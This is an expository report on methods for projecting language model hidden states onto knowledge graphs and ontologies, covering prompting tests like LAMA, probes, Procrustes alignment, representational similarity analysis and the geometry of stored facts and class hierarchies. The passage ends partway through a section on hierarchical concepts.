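# Mapping language model representations onto knowledge graphs and ontologies

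## Knowledge graphs, ontologies and the vectors inside a language model

A knowledge graph holds facts as entities joined by labelled relations, such as (Amsterdam, country, Netherlands). An ontology formally defines the classes those entities belong to and how the classes are ordered, for instance that every city is a settlement. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn much of the same information from text, but they store it as long lists of numbers in which no entry is labelled "Amsterdam" or "city". Several families of methods translate those numbers back into entities, relations and classes. Researchers use these methods to find out what a model has stored and whether it uses a category like "city" when it produces an answer, which is harder to determine.

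### Triples, classes and subsumption

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains a common format for graph data. In W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a triple has a subject, a predicate (the relation) and an object, and a graph is simply a set of triples. A very small graph has three:

- (Amsterdam, instance of, city)
- (Amsterdam, country, Netherlands)
- (city, subclass of, settlement)

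Amsterdam appears twice here but is one node, with two arrows leaving it. To assert a triple is to claim that the relation holds between the two things. In practice the nodes are identifiers rather than words. Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that volunteers edit, gives each item a number beginning with Q and each relation a number beginning with P. For example, "instance of" is P31, "subclass of" is P279 and "country" is P17.

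People still disagree about what counts as a knowledge graph. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) trace the phrase back to at least 1972 and its current use to Google's announcement of a product by that name in 2012. They define a knowledge graph broadly, with nodes that represent entities of interest and edges that represent relations between them. They also distinguish simple statements, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile", from quantified ones, such as "all capitals are cities". A single edge can represent a simple statement, but the graph needs an ontology or a set of rules to represent a quantified one, which in this example applies to every capital, including those not yet entered.

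The two triples about Amsterdam are facts about an individual. The triple about city and settlement is a statement about classes, and it licenses an inference:

if (x, instance of, c) and (c, subclass of, d), then (x, instance of, d).

So Amsterdam is a settlement, although nobody wrote that triple down. Subsumption is the relation between a class and a broader class that contains it. Wikidata's *subclass of (P279)* page defines it by the same rule, "all instances of these items are instances of those items", and warns editors not to confuse it with "instance of".

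English uses "is a" both for subclasses and for instances, so the two are easy to confuse. WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton that groups nouns into sets of synonyms and orders them from narrow to broad, originally encoded "a peach is a drupe" and "Berlin is a city" in the same way. Miller and Hristea (2006), in *WordNet Nouns*, show why this is a mistake with the sentence "Women are numerous", which is true of the class but nonsense when applied to Rosa Parks. They went through 24,073 candidate synonym sets by hand and tagged 7,671 as instances. Some cases required judgment. Hristea considered the Bible an instance of a sacred text, like the Mahabharata. Miller considered it a class, because WordNet lists the Vulgate, the King James and other versions beneath it. The final tagging treats it as a class.

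Conventions like these matter when someone uses a graph to check what a method extracts from a model. According to *Instances and Classes*, a tutorial on Wikidata, editors record George Lucas as an instance of human and list "film director" under occupation. A method that read "film director" off a model's internal vector for Lucas would not match Wikidata's "instance of", even though Lucas belongs to the class of film directors. Gaps in the graph cause a similar problem. OWL, the most widely used ontology language, makes what Hogan and colleagues describe as the open-world assumption, under which a missing triple may still be true. If a method extracts a triple that the graph lacks, the model may be wrong or the graph may be incomplete.

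### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, often of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, attention heads bring in information from other token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at its own position. Both add their output to what was already there:

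$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, $a$ is the combined output of the attention heads and $m$ is the output of the MLP. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. The running sum at each token is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is called a hidden state.

The model works with unlabelled numbers until the last step, which maps them back to words. In that step, it multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get one score per vocabulary item, adds an offset $b$, and turns the scores into probabilities with $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$.

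Many methods read the hidden state at the last token of an entity's name because that is the first position where the hidden state can reflect the whole name. In most current models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In "Sunshine Coast, British Columbia", for example, the hidden state at "Sunshine" cannot reflect "Columbia".

The prompts "Amsterdam is an instance of" and "Amsterdam is in the country of" produce the same hidden state at "Amsterdam" in every layer, because they begin with the same tokens and later tokens cannot affect earlier positions. If that vector carries the information that Amsterdam is a city and that it is in the Netherlands, it carries both facts whichever question follows. The model has to select the relevant fact at later positions, up to the recall position, which is the token just before the answer. A method that reads only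 the subject's vector therefore has to separate the two facts itself.

### The older approach: asking the model

The first large effort to extract triples from language models used the models' answers rather than their hidden states. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built a test named LAMA that turns each triple into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checks how highly the model ranks the recorded object among about 21,000 candidate words. Their best model, BERT-large, fills gaps using the words on both sides. On 34,039 facts from 41 Wikidata relations, it ranked the recorded object first 32.3% of the time. That was close to the 33.8% of a conventional system that extracted relations from sentences known to contain the facts, and well above the 22.0% from always guessing a relation's most common objects. BERT-large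 scored 74.5% on relations with a single answer on each side, like "capital of", but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations.

Petroni and colleagues argued that such scores are a lower bound, since a different wording might draw out a fact that theirs missed. One of their examples supports this. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", the model ranked "dogs" first and "dog" third, which counts as a miss.

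Later work found that sensitivity to prompt wording was a serious weakness. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, a survey by Safavi and Koutra (2021), reports that BERT's accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negations to the prompts, and that similar models often gave inconsistent answers to paraphrases of the same question. Researchers could raise scores by searching automatically for better prompts, but an optimised prompt can overfit to the distribution of answers, in which case some of the measured knowledge comes from the prompt rather than the model.

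Other researchers compared whole graphs instead of single facts. Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi (2021), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction*, built graphs from the gap-filling answers of a BERT-like model at several points in its training. On questions about birthplaces, its graph was approximately 141 edits away from a fully trained model's graph after one pass through the data, and about 122 edits away after seven. Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, tested structure directly, including chains of two "subclass of" steps. When GPT-4 got both single steps right, it also got the combined step right 29% of the time. This shows that a model can output the links of a hierarchy without outputting what follows from them, but it is weak evidence about current systems, because GPT-4 is now an old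 model and the score covers only the chains where it got both single steps right.

Prompting now works well for extracting facts from a model. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) start from one entity, prompt a model for triples about it, and repeat the process with the entities that appear as objects. Because "Munich" names both a city and a 2005 film, they include a description of the intended entity in each prompt. The result has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. Human judges marked 94.5% of 200 sampled triples as true and 2% as false. This is not comparable with BERT's 32.3%, because LAMA tests facts selected from the graph, while Hu and colleagues score whatever triples the model generates. The *Amsterdam* entry in an earlier GPTKB release contained two of the three triples above, the ones about the city itself.

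The answers do not show how the model arrived at them. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might only have learned which words tend to occur together. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) likewise object that a correct label in a test of ontological knowledge does not reveal the mechanism behind it. Two models could yield the same triple by outputting "Netherlands", one because the word often appears near "Amsterdam" and the other because it represents Amsterdam as a city and looks up that city's country.

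### What a projection has to specify

A projection is any map from hidden states to elements of a graph or ontology. Two very different projections can both be said to "find Amsterdam's country", so a claim about one is hard to assess until four things are specified.

The first choice is which activation to read, which includes the layer, the token position, and whether to use the whole residual stream or the output of one component. Zhang and colleagues mostly use a single layer at the subject's token, and in some variants a window of neighbouring layers. A result at one layer may not hold at the next, because each layer adds to the residual stream.

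The kind of map needed also depends on the graph element, which might be an entity (the Netherlands), a class (city), a relation or a complete triple. An entity or a class can correspond to a point or a direction in the vector space, but the relation "country" has to correspond to something that takes Amsterdam to the Netherlands and Santiago to Chile. A linear relational embedding, for instance, represents such a relation by one affine map. Subsumption, as in "city is a subclass of settlement", is about how two whole classes relate to each other, so a vector for Amsterdam alone cannot establish it.

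Researchers also have to say how they obtained the map. They can train it on examples labelled from the graph, or compute it from the model's own weights, for example by applying the output matrix $W$ to a hidden state from a middle layer to see which words score highly. They can also use a sparse autoencoder to write each activation as a sum of a few learned features, then look for features that match ontology terms. The more a map has learned from the graph, the greater the risk that the answer comes from the map rather than the model, as can also happen with an over-optimised prompt.

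Finally, studies need to define what counts as success. Suppose a model wrongly completes "Amsterdam is in the country of" with "Belgium". A projection that yields Belgium is faithful to the model but fails against the gold object, the one recorded in the reference graph, while a projection that yields the Netherlands matches the gold object but is unfaithful to the model. Zhang and colleagues avoid this conflict by keeping only prompts that the model already answers acceptably, which is sensible for studying mechanisms but leaves out the facts that the model gets wrong. Both standards also need a baseline, because guessing common objects scores 22.0% on LAMA without any knowledge of the subject.

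### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states. To probe for "city", they might collect the vectors $h$ of several hundred entities, half of them cities, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, is high for the cities. If this works on names outside the training data, the hidden states contain information that lets a weighted sum separate the two groups. The property that the probe detects depends on which non-cities were in the training data. If they were all people, the probe may have learned to detect places in general, and it would label the Netherlands a city. Distinguishing "city" from "settlement" requires villages among the non-cities, because every city is also a settlement. Even a well-designed probe shows only that the information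 is available, and the model may not use it.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change an activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes as they predicted. Zhang and colleagues take a base entity, Amsterdam, and a source entity, Australia, and copy part of Australia's hidden state into Amsterdam's. If that part carries the ontology class, the prompt "Amsterdam is an instance of" should now produce "country", while a question about which country Amsterdam belongs to should still produce "Netherlands". The second condition matters because copying the entire vector could also change the class, but it would replace Amsterdam's whole representation with Australia's and so would not show where the class is encoded. A successful intervention is evidence that the altered part can drive the answer, but it does not rule out other routes through the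 model to the same answer.

### What "graph alignment" and "relational tracing" cover

"Graph alignment" and "relational tracing" each refer to a group of methods rather than one established algorithm. Graph alignment methods match a model's vectors to the elements of a graph. They do this by fitting a map between two whole vector spaces, looking for a class hierarchy in the geometry of hidden states, or pairing single features with ontology terms. Relational tracing methods follow how a model produces the object of a relation from the subject's vector as that vector passes through the layers, or they approximate that process.

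In the database literature, "alignment" often means merging two graphs or ontologies, which *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (Kalinowski and An, 2020) calls "graph-to-graph alignment". For example, two teams that have each built an ontology of the same field may want to combine them and match the duplicates. Pairing Wikidata's Amsterdam with the Amsterdam in another graph is also graph-to-graph alignment, and it needs no language model. The survey's word-to-graph and sentence-to-graph alignment are closer to the subject of this report, since they connect vectors for text with vectors for graph elements.

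Feeding graph data to a model is also different from projection. *The Graph Language* (2026) describes a system that takes a question, extracts the relevant part of a knowledge graph and passes it through an intermediate module to a language model, which answers the question. Other systems use the graph in training, and Safavi and Koutra sort these by whether the model learns from the graph's entities alone or also from its triples. In all such cases, information flows from the graph into the model. A projection runs the other way and leaves the model's weights unchanged, and even an intervention changes its activations only during a single run.

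## Aligning a model's vector space with a knowledge graph's

One way to project a language model onto a knowledge graph is to turn the graph into vectors too, then fit a map from the model's vectors to the graph's. The graph's vectors come from a knowledge graph embedding, which learns a vector for each entity and relation from the triples alone. If a model trained only on text arranges entities much as the graph embedding does, a simple map fitted on some of the entities should also put the rest in the right places.

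### Learning vectors from triples

TransE, one of the simplest graph embeddings, treats a relation as a step through the space. *Semantic Interpretation of BERT embeddings with Knowledge Graphs* (De Bellis, Biancofiore and colleagues, 2023) gives its rule as $h + r \approx t$, where $h$, $r$ and $t$ are the vectors of the subject, the relation and the object. For example, if "country" is the step (0, 3) in an invented two-dimensional space and Amsterdam is at (1, 0), the Netherlands should be near (1, 3). Likewise, if Santiago is at (4, 1), Chile should be near (4, 4).

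Training starts from random vectors. For each true triple, the algorithm makes a false one by swapping the subject or the object, for instance (Amsterdam, country, Chile), and then adjusts the vectors to reduce

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma + \lVert h + r - t\rVert - \lVert h' + r - t'\rVert\big)$$

where $h'$ and $t'$ belong to the false triple. This loss is zero once the true triple fits better than the false one by at least the margin $\gamma$. Without false triples, the algorithm could satisfy the rule perfectly by giving every entity the same vector and every relation a step of zero.

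Rotterdam is also in the Netherlands, so the rule pulls its vector towards (1, 0), next to Amsterdam. In general, entities that share relations and objects become neighbours. But the rule can't always be satisfied exactly. Amsterdam and Santiago are both instances of city, which pulls them together, but if their vectors coincided, "country" would take both to the same place. TransE can therefore only fit these triples approximately. A variant called TransH first projects the two entities in a triple onto a plane specific to the relation, so that entities can coincide there and differ elsewhere. DistMult scores a triple by multiplying the three vectors component by component and adding up the results, rather than treating the relation as a step. ComplEx does something similar with complex numbers. These methods can produce different neighbourhoods from the same triples.

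### Fitting a map and testing it

Alignment needs a list of entities that have a vector in both spaces. Let the columns of $X$ be the model's vectors and the columns of $Y$ the graph's vectors for the same entities in the same order. Researchers set some pairs aside and fit a map on the others, often by solving the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$\min_{\Omega}\ \lVert \Omega X - Y\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Omega^{\top}\Omega = I$$

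The alignment minimises the sum of the squared distances between each mapped vector and its partner. The map can only rotate or reflect the vectors, which preserves all distances and angles between them, so entities that are far apart in the model stay far apart.

*Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) describes an exact solution to the problem. Singular value decomposition factors any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. For the product $YX^{\top}$, these factors are $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V^{\top}$, and the best map is $\Omega = UV^{\top}$, which omits the stretch $\Sigma$.

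The following invented vectors are small enough to check by hand:

| Entity | Model's vector | Graph's vector | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | fitting |
| Netherlands | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | fitting |
| Santiago | (1, 2) | (−1.8, 1.1) | testing |

The two fitting pairs give

$$YX^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1\\ 4 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Omega = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

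which is a 90-degree anticlockwise rotation. It carries Santiago from (1, 2) to (−2, 1), about 0.2 from Santiago's graph vector. If Chile's graph vector is at (−1, 3), it is about 2.2 away, so Santiago is the nearest neighbour and the test counts as a success.

Only Santiago provides evidence here, because it was held out when the map was fitted. In two dimensions, an unrestricted linear map can send any two vectors that do not lie on the same line through the origin to any two targets, so it would have fitted Amsterdam and the Netherlands perfectly even if the graph's vectors had been random. A rotation is less likely to fit by chance because the vectors' lengths and the angle between them must already match, but it still needs to be tested on a held-out entity.

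Ridge regression is the main alternative to Procrustes. It predicts each coordinate of the graph's space separately, as a weighted sum of the model's coordinates, with a penalty on large weights. This map can stretch and shrink directions, so it can pick up weak patterns that would stay obscured by stronger ones under a rotation. More flexible maps do not always match items better, however. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models that each learned a single language. One Procrustes rotation raised the share of sentences matched with their translations from 0.2% to 88.7%. An affine map and a small neural network both brought the vectors closer to their targets on average than the rotation did, but retrieved fewer correct translations.

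The usual score is precision at $k$, the share of held-out entities whose true partner is among the $k$ graph vectors nearest to the mapped vector. The score involves only entities, so TransE's vector for the relation "country" isn't used after training. A successful alignment shows that Amsterdam's vector lands near the right entities, but not how Amsterdam is related to them.

### Comparing distances without a map

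Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the two spaces without fitting a map between them. Researchers compute the distance between each pair of entities in the model's space, do the same in the graph's space, and measure how well the two lists of distances agree. Rotating either space does not change the result, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

How similar the two spaces appear depends heavily on the measure of agreement. Suppose the model's distances are 1 for Amsterdam–Rotterdam, 2 for Amsterdam–Santiago and 2 for Rotterdam–Santiago, while the graph's are 2, 1 and 2. Amsterdam's nearest neighbour is Rotterdam in the model but Santiago in the graph. The cosine similarity of the two lists of distances is still 0.89, because distances are never negative and any two lists of similar positive numbers point in roughly the same direction. Spearman correlation,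 which compares only the rank order, is −0.5.

Even a rank correlation needs a baseline, because the raw value can overstate the agreement. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) applied RSA to two domains inside one model, water words such as "icy water" and Celsius temperatures. They computed differences between concepts within each domain, such as from icy water to boiling water, and tested whether the similarities among the water differences matched those among the corresponding temperature differences. In Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, the correlation was 0.62. When they shuffled the labels, it still averaged 0.31, because two differences that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the pairing. The correlation was clearly higher for the real pairing than for the shuffled ones, and this result held in OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3.

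RSA still requires researchers to know which vector goes with which node. Gromov-Wasserstein matching tries to work this out from the distances. Let $C_{ik}$ be the distance between model vectors $i$ and $k$, and $C'_{jl}$ the distance between graph vectors $j$ and $l$. The method looks for a table of weights $\Gamma$, where $\Gamma_{ij}$ is how strongly to match $i$ with $j$, that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(C_{ik} - C'_{jl})^2\ \Gamma_{ij}\,\Gamma_{kl}$$

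under the condition that every entity has a fixed total weight to distribute. The sum is small when entities that are close together in one space match entities that are equally close in the other. Suppose three unnamed model vectors are 2, 3 and 4 apart, and so are three graph vectors. Only one matching makes all the distances agree. If both triangles were equilateral, all six matchings would fit equally well, and the method could not choose between them. Sets of near-interchangeable entities in a real graph, such as thousands of villages that each have the same few triples, would cause the same trouble.

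Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed the method to align word vectors in two languages, where it performed about as well as the best unsupervised systems of the time. Matching large vocabularies takes a lot of computation, so they suggest matching a subset first and then using the matched pairs to fit a Procrustes map for the remaining words.

### The 2023 comparison with Wikidata

*Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, by Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), is the largest comparison between language models and graph embeddings. They encoded 20,000 common English words with each of 21 models from four families, and paired the words with ready-made Wikidata embeddings from TransE, ComplEx and BigGraph, which places linked entities close together. They fitted maps between the two spaces on 80% of the words and tested them on the other 4,000. Procrustes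 needs both spaces to have the same number of dimensions, so they first compressed the models' vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.

Random guessing would put the right word first once in 4,000 tries, and among the nearest 50 in 1.25% of tries. These are the Procrustes results at 50 for the largest model in each family:

| Model | TransE | ComplEx | BigGraph |
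|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 65.1% | 47.8% | 27.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 52.9% | 44.4% | 20.3% |
| BERT-base | 50.8% | 39.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23.5% | 22.8% | 12.6% |

Within each family, larger models generally aligned better. Christiansen and colleagues concluded that language models organise concepts in a human-like way and that this settles the debate over whether they can understand language in a non-trivial sense. A workshop version has a more cautious title, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*.

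All the scores in the table are far above chance, so the two kinds of space share structure. The stronger conclusion does not follow, partly because precision at 50 is a coarse measure. A map that captured only word frequency, and placed each word in the correct tenth of the frequency range, would narrow 4,000 candidates to 400 and score 12.5%. The experiment did not control for frequency, which is a plausible confound because words that are common in text probably also tend to have well-connected Wikidata entries. Frequency alone is unlikely to explain 65.1%, but it could account for all of Pythia's 12.6% on BigGraph. A map that also sorted the words correctly into ten equally large topics, independent of frequency, would narrow the candidates to 40 and score 100%. High scores are therefore compatible with fairly rough knowledge of what kind of thing each word names. A better test would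 draw the wrong candidates from words of the same frequency and type.

Christiansen and colleagues' result is also limited to entities with one-word names, which leaves out most people, films and organisations. A word with several meanings has one vector in this setup, while Wikidata has a separate node for each meaning. This ambiguity lowered the scores. For ada-002 on TransE, precision at 50 was 81.3% for words with one meaning in WordNet, 76.0% for words with two or three, and 67.5% for words with four or more. All three figures are above the overall 65.1%, probably because each group had a smaller pool of candidates, so only the downward trend is informative.

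The choice of graph embedding mattered even more than ambiguity. On the same words, ada-002 scored 65.1% with TransE and 27.6% with BigGraph. Common words scored higher than place names with TransE but lower with BigGraph. An alignment score thus measures agreement with one embedding of Wikidata, and a low score may mean that the embedding represents Wikidata poorly.

The trend with size is also less clear than it looks. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and beat Pythia-6.9B, which is about 60 times larger, on all three embeddings. OpenAI built the top scorer, ada-002, to compare texts rather than generate them. Larger models also have longer vectors, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the chance level of common similarity scores depends on vector length. Correcting for this and for the number of layers removed most of the evidence that different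 models converge on the same overall geometry, although agreement between nearest neighbours remained significant. Compressing vectors to a common size partly protects the Procrustes results from the effect of vector length, but it cannot help the smallest models. BERT-tiny's vectors have 128 numbers, too few to fill TransE's 512 dimensions however well the model organises its concepts.

The number of candidates matters too. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) examined an earlier finding that the nearest neighbours of items in better language models overlap more with those in image models, and found that this trend weakened as the pool of candidates grew. Wikidata has millions of entities, far more than a pool of 4,000 words.

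Wikidata is an indirect measure of how people organise concepts, and studies that compare models with people directly have found differences. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 concepts. Measuring alignment with Wikidata would hardly detect this sensorimotor gap, since its triples seldom record how a thing feels or smells. An earlier study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues), reached its conclusion using three techniques from cognitive psychology.

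Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with Wikidata embeddings on current models. Cowley and colleagues recently applied one of the same methods to Gemma 2, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3, but they compared parts of a model with each other. The best alignment scores against a knowledge graph therefore still come from models released in 2023 or earlier.

### Giving the map more help from the graph

Other experiments use the graph's triples or classes to fit the map. One approach trains a matrix $M$ on last-layer vectors so that the cosine similarity of $Mx_a$ and $Mx_b$ predicts how close entities $a$ and $b$ are in Wikidata. The predictions correlate with the real proximities, which suggests that some subspace of the last layer reflects which entities are linked. But cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so this map cannot distinguish (city, subclass of, settlement) from (settlement,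 subclass of, city). It also does not identify the relation between two entities.

De Bellis and colleagues froze BERT's vectors for 13,667 entities from Freebase, an older knowledge graph, and trained TransE to learn only the relation vectors. They tested it on link prediction, in which the system is given a triple with one entity missing and ranks all the candidates. Ordinary TransE, which also learns the entity vectors, ranked the right entity in the top ten 45.9% of the time. With BERT's frozen vectors, the figure was 25.0% when BERT was given only the entity's name and 28.7% when it was also given a short description. De Bellis and colleagues take the closeness of 28.7% to ordinary DistMult's 33.8% as a sign that BERT's space contains the structure of a knowledge graph. It contains some of that structure, but a relation vector can also get some answers right just by pointing to common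 objects. Repeating the test with random entity vectors would show how many.

They also trained a small neural network for each of 20 Wikidata classes, such as human, film and city, to decide from an entity's BERT vector whether it belonged to the class. Accuracy was high for every class and highest for humans. The classifiers for "city", "big city" and "U.S. city" accepted nearly all the right entities but also many wrong ones, because the three classes overlap so much. These results link regions of BERT's space to ontology classes, but the vectors came from inputs that included the entity's description. BERT also uses later words, so a mention of a city after "Amsterdam" can affect the vector at "Amsterdam". A classifier might therefore be detecting information from the input rather than something BERT learned in training. Later sections cover finer distinctions between classes and the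 control baselines that probes need.

### Two ways to store a graph

It is not obvious why a model's vectors should resemble a graph, since a network can store facts using entity vectors that are unrelated to each other. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) contrast this associative memory with what they call geometric memory in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*.

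In associative memory, each entity $u$ has a random or near-random vector $\Phi(u)$, and a weight matrix holds the facts:

$$W = \sum_{(u,v)\,\in\,E} \Phi(u)\,\Phi(v)^{\top}, \qquad \text{score}(u,v) = \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v)$$

The sum runs over the edges $E$ of the graph. If the entity vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the score is 1 when the graph has an edge from $u$ to $v$, and 0 otherwise. Any two entity vectors are then $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so aligning them with a graph embedding would find no correspondence, even though the model encoded every fact in the graph.

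In geometric memory, the simplest score for two entities $u$ and $v$ is $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$, with no matrix in between. The arrangement of the entity vectors encodes the facts, and the score reflects how many steps apart two entities are in the graph, even if they never appeared together in training. Aligning a model's vector space with a knowledge graph's can work if the model stores facts this way.

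To find out which kind of memory networks develop, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one root. The transformer memorised every edge individually. For 75% of the paths, it also learned to name the first node after the root when given the node at the far end. They then tested it on the remaining paths. A network using associative memory would have to look up the previous node, then the one before that, and so on for six to ten steps, and the training gave no feedback on the intermediate steps. Learning such a chain from the final answer alone should take time exponential in its length. The transformer nevertheless reached up to 100% accuracy on these paths, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

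The model may have chosen among the root's neighbours by comparing entity vectors. The two ends of a path had more similar vectors than nodes from different paths, so the model could pick the neighbour most similar to the given node in one step instead of ten. The same similarity pattern appeared in a model trained only on single edges, so the path-finding task had not caused it.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations for why training moves from associative memory to a geometric arrangement. On small graphs, the same kind of network could fit the edges with its entity vectors frozen at random values, so it did not lack the capacity for associative memory. Associative memory was also no harder to learn, since on a tiny graph it formed within two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. For sparse graphs, the geometric arrangement is no more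 compact than associative memory. They leave open why training moves on to it.

There is a partial explanation for where the long-range information comes from. Write the graph as a matrix $A$ with a 1 for each edge, and decompose it as $A = Q\Lambda Q^{\top}$, where $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues. Paths of $\ell$ steps correspond to $A^{\ell} = Q\Lambda^{\ell}Q^{\top}$. If two eigenvalues are 2 and 1, they become 64 and 1 after six steps, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues dominate over long distances. In a simplified two-layer network, training favoured these eigenvectors without any apparent pressure to do so. An entity vector built mostly from them carries information about distant nodes, even though the network was trained only on single edges.

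In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small transformers to name a neighbour of each node in 60-node graphs. All the models memorised their graphs almost perfectly, but the distances between their vectors did not always correspond to the distances in the graph. The rank correlation between the two was 0.63 for small-world graphs, which have tight local clusters and a few long-range links, and only 0.04 for simple chains and cycles.

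Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also observed arrangements in which adjacent nodes are far apart and nodes two steps from each other are close together. They count these as geometric because a suitable probe could still recover the graph, although comparing distances alone would not detect them. Reddy and colleagues attribute their own result to symmetry, since training does not favor one arrangement over another where nodes are interchangeable. But a chain that runs in one direction has no formally interchangeable nodes, so they have to use a looser notion of symmetry to cover it.

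Shared neighbours may be a simpler explanation. In a one-way chain, no two nodes have the same successor, so the model never has to give similar answers for different nodes. Nearby nodes in a small-world graph, however, have many neighbours in common. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that entities with more overlapping attributes had more similar vectors in a trained model. Such overlap is common in real knowledge graphs, where thousands of cities have the same class and many have the same country. Geometric structure is therefore more likely in a model trained on Wikidata facts than the results for chains suggest.

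### Facts added together in one vector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), uses "geometric" in a different sense. They propose that a subject's vector is a sum of codes, one for each fact about the subject. Amsterdam's vector would contain a code for "country: Netherlands" and a code for "instance of: city", and the MLP would pick out the one needed to answer the question. Amsterdam's vector does not have to be close to the Netherlands' vector for this to work.

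One-layer transformers were trained on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations each, with objects assigned at random so that there were no patterns to exploit. When the network could learn its entity vectors, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise all the facts. With frozen random vectors, it needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. A separate linear map for each relation recovered the object almost perfectly from the learned vectors, but did no better than chance with the frozen ones.

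Ravfogel and colleagues found stronger evidence through an intervention. They froze a trained network, invented new facts, and used the codes they had identified to write those facts into the subjects' vectors. The network answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. The facts were therefore in the vectors, and the MLP had learned a general way of selecting a fact from a vector. In networks with too few dimensions, 78% to 84% of mistakes gave an object that belonged to the right subject but the wrong relation, as if a question about Amsterdam's country had produced "city".

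This scheme would also explain why alignment works as well as it does. If the codes for different facts are nearly perpendicular and equally long, the dot product of two subjects' vectors is roughly proportional to the number of facts they share. Amsterdam's vector would have a larger dot product with Rotterdam's, because the two cities share a country and a class, than with Santiago's, which shares only the class. Entities would then have similar neighbours in the model and in TransE, which also places entities with the same relations and objects close together, even if the model never represented the graph as a whole.

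Evidence from full-sized language models is correlational so far. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. The probes predicted the object's output vector from the hidden state at the subject's last token. In the three models tested on Wikidata facts they could recall, the probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common object. The probes worked best about three quarters of the way through the network. They were less accurate on the input vectors, which suggests that much of the linear relationship between subject and object forms as the subject passes through the layers.

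## Finding class hierarchies in hidden states

Finding "mammal is a subclass of animal" in a model's vectors requires a way to tell parent from child, which symmetric measures like cosine similarity cannot provide. Early tests of subsumption avoided this problem by giving models text instead of examining their vectors. *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (He et al., 2023) turned subclass statements from ontologies into pairs of sentences and tested whether models could tell if the first implied the second. The models of the time did worse at this than at ordinary inference between sentences, but improved a lot when given a few examples. More recent work looks for the hierarchy in the vectors themselves.

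### A parent class as a component of its subclasses

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a vector perpendicular to it. They derive this from a requirement on steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to change the output. They work at the model's last step, where a word's score is the dot product of the final hidden state with the word's output vector, its row in the matrix $W$. They define a vector as representing "animal" if adding it makes animal words more probable without changing the odds between one kind of animal and another. A vector that also favoured mammals over birds would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

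It follows that all animal words must have the same dot product with the animal vector, since adding the vector would otherwise favour some animals over others. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues then prove that for a class $w$ and any subclass $z$,

$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0$$

where $\ell_w$ and $\ell_z$ are the two class vectors. The difference $\ell_z - \ell_w$ is what separates mammals from other animals, and the animal vector must not affect that.

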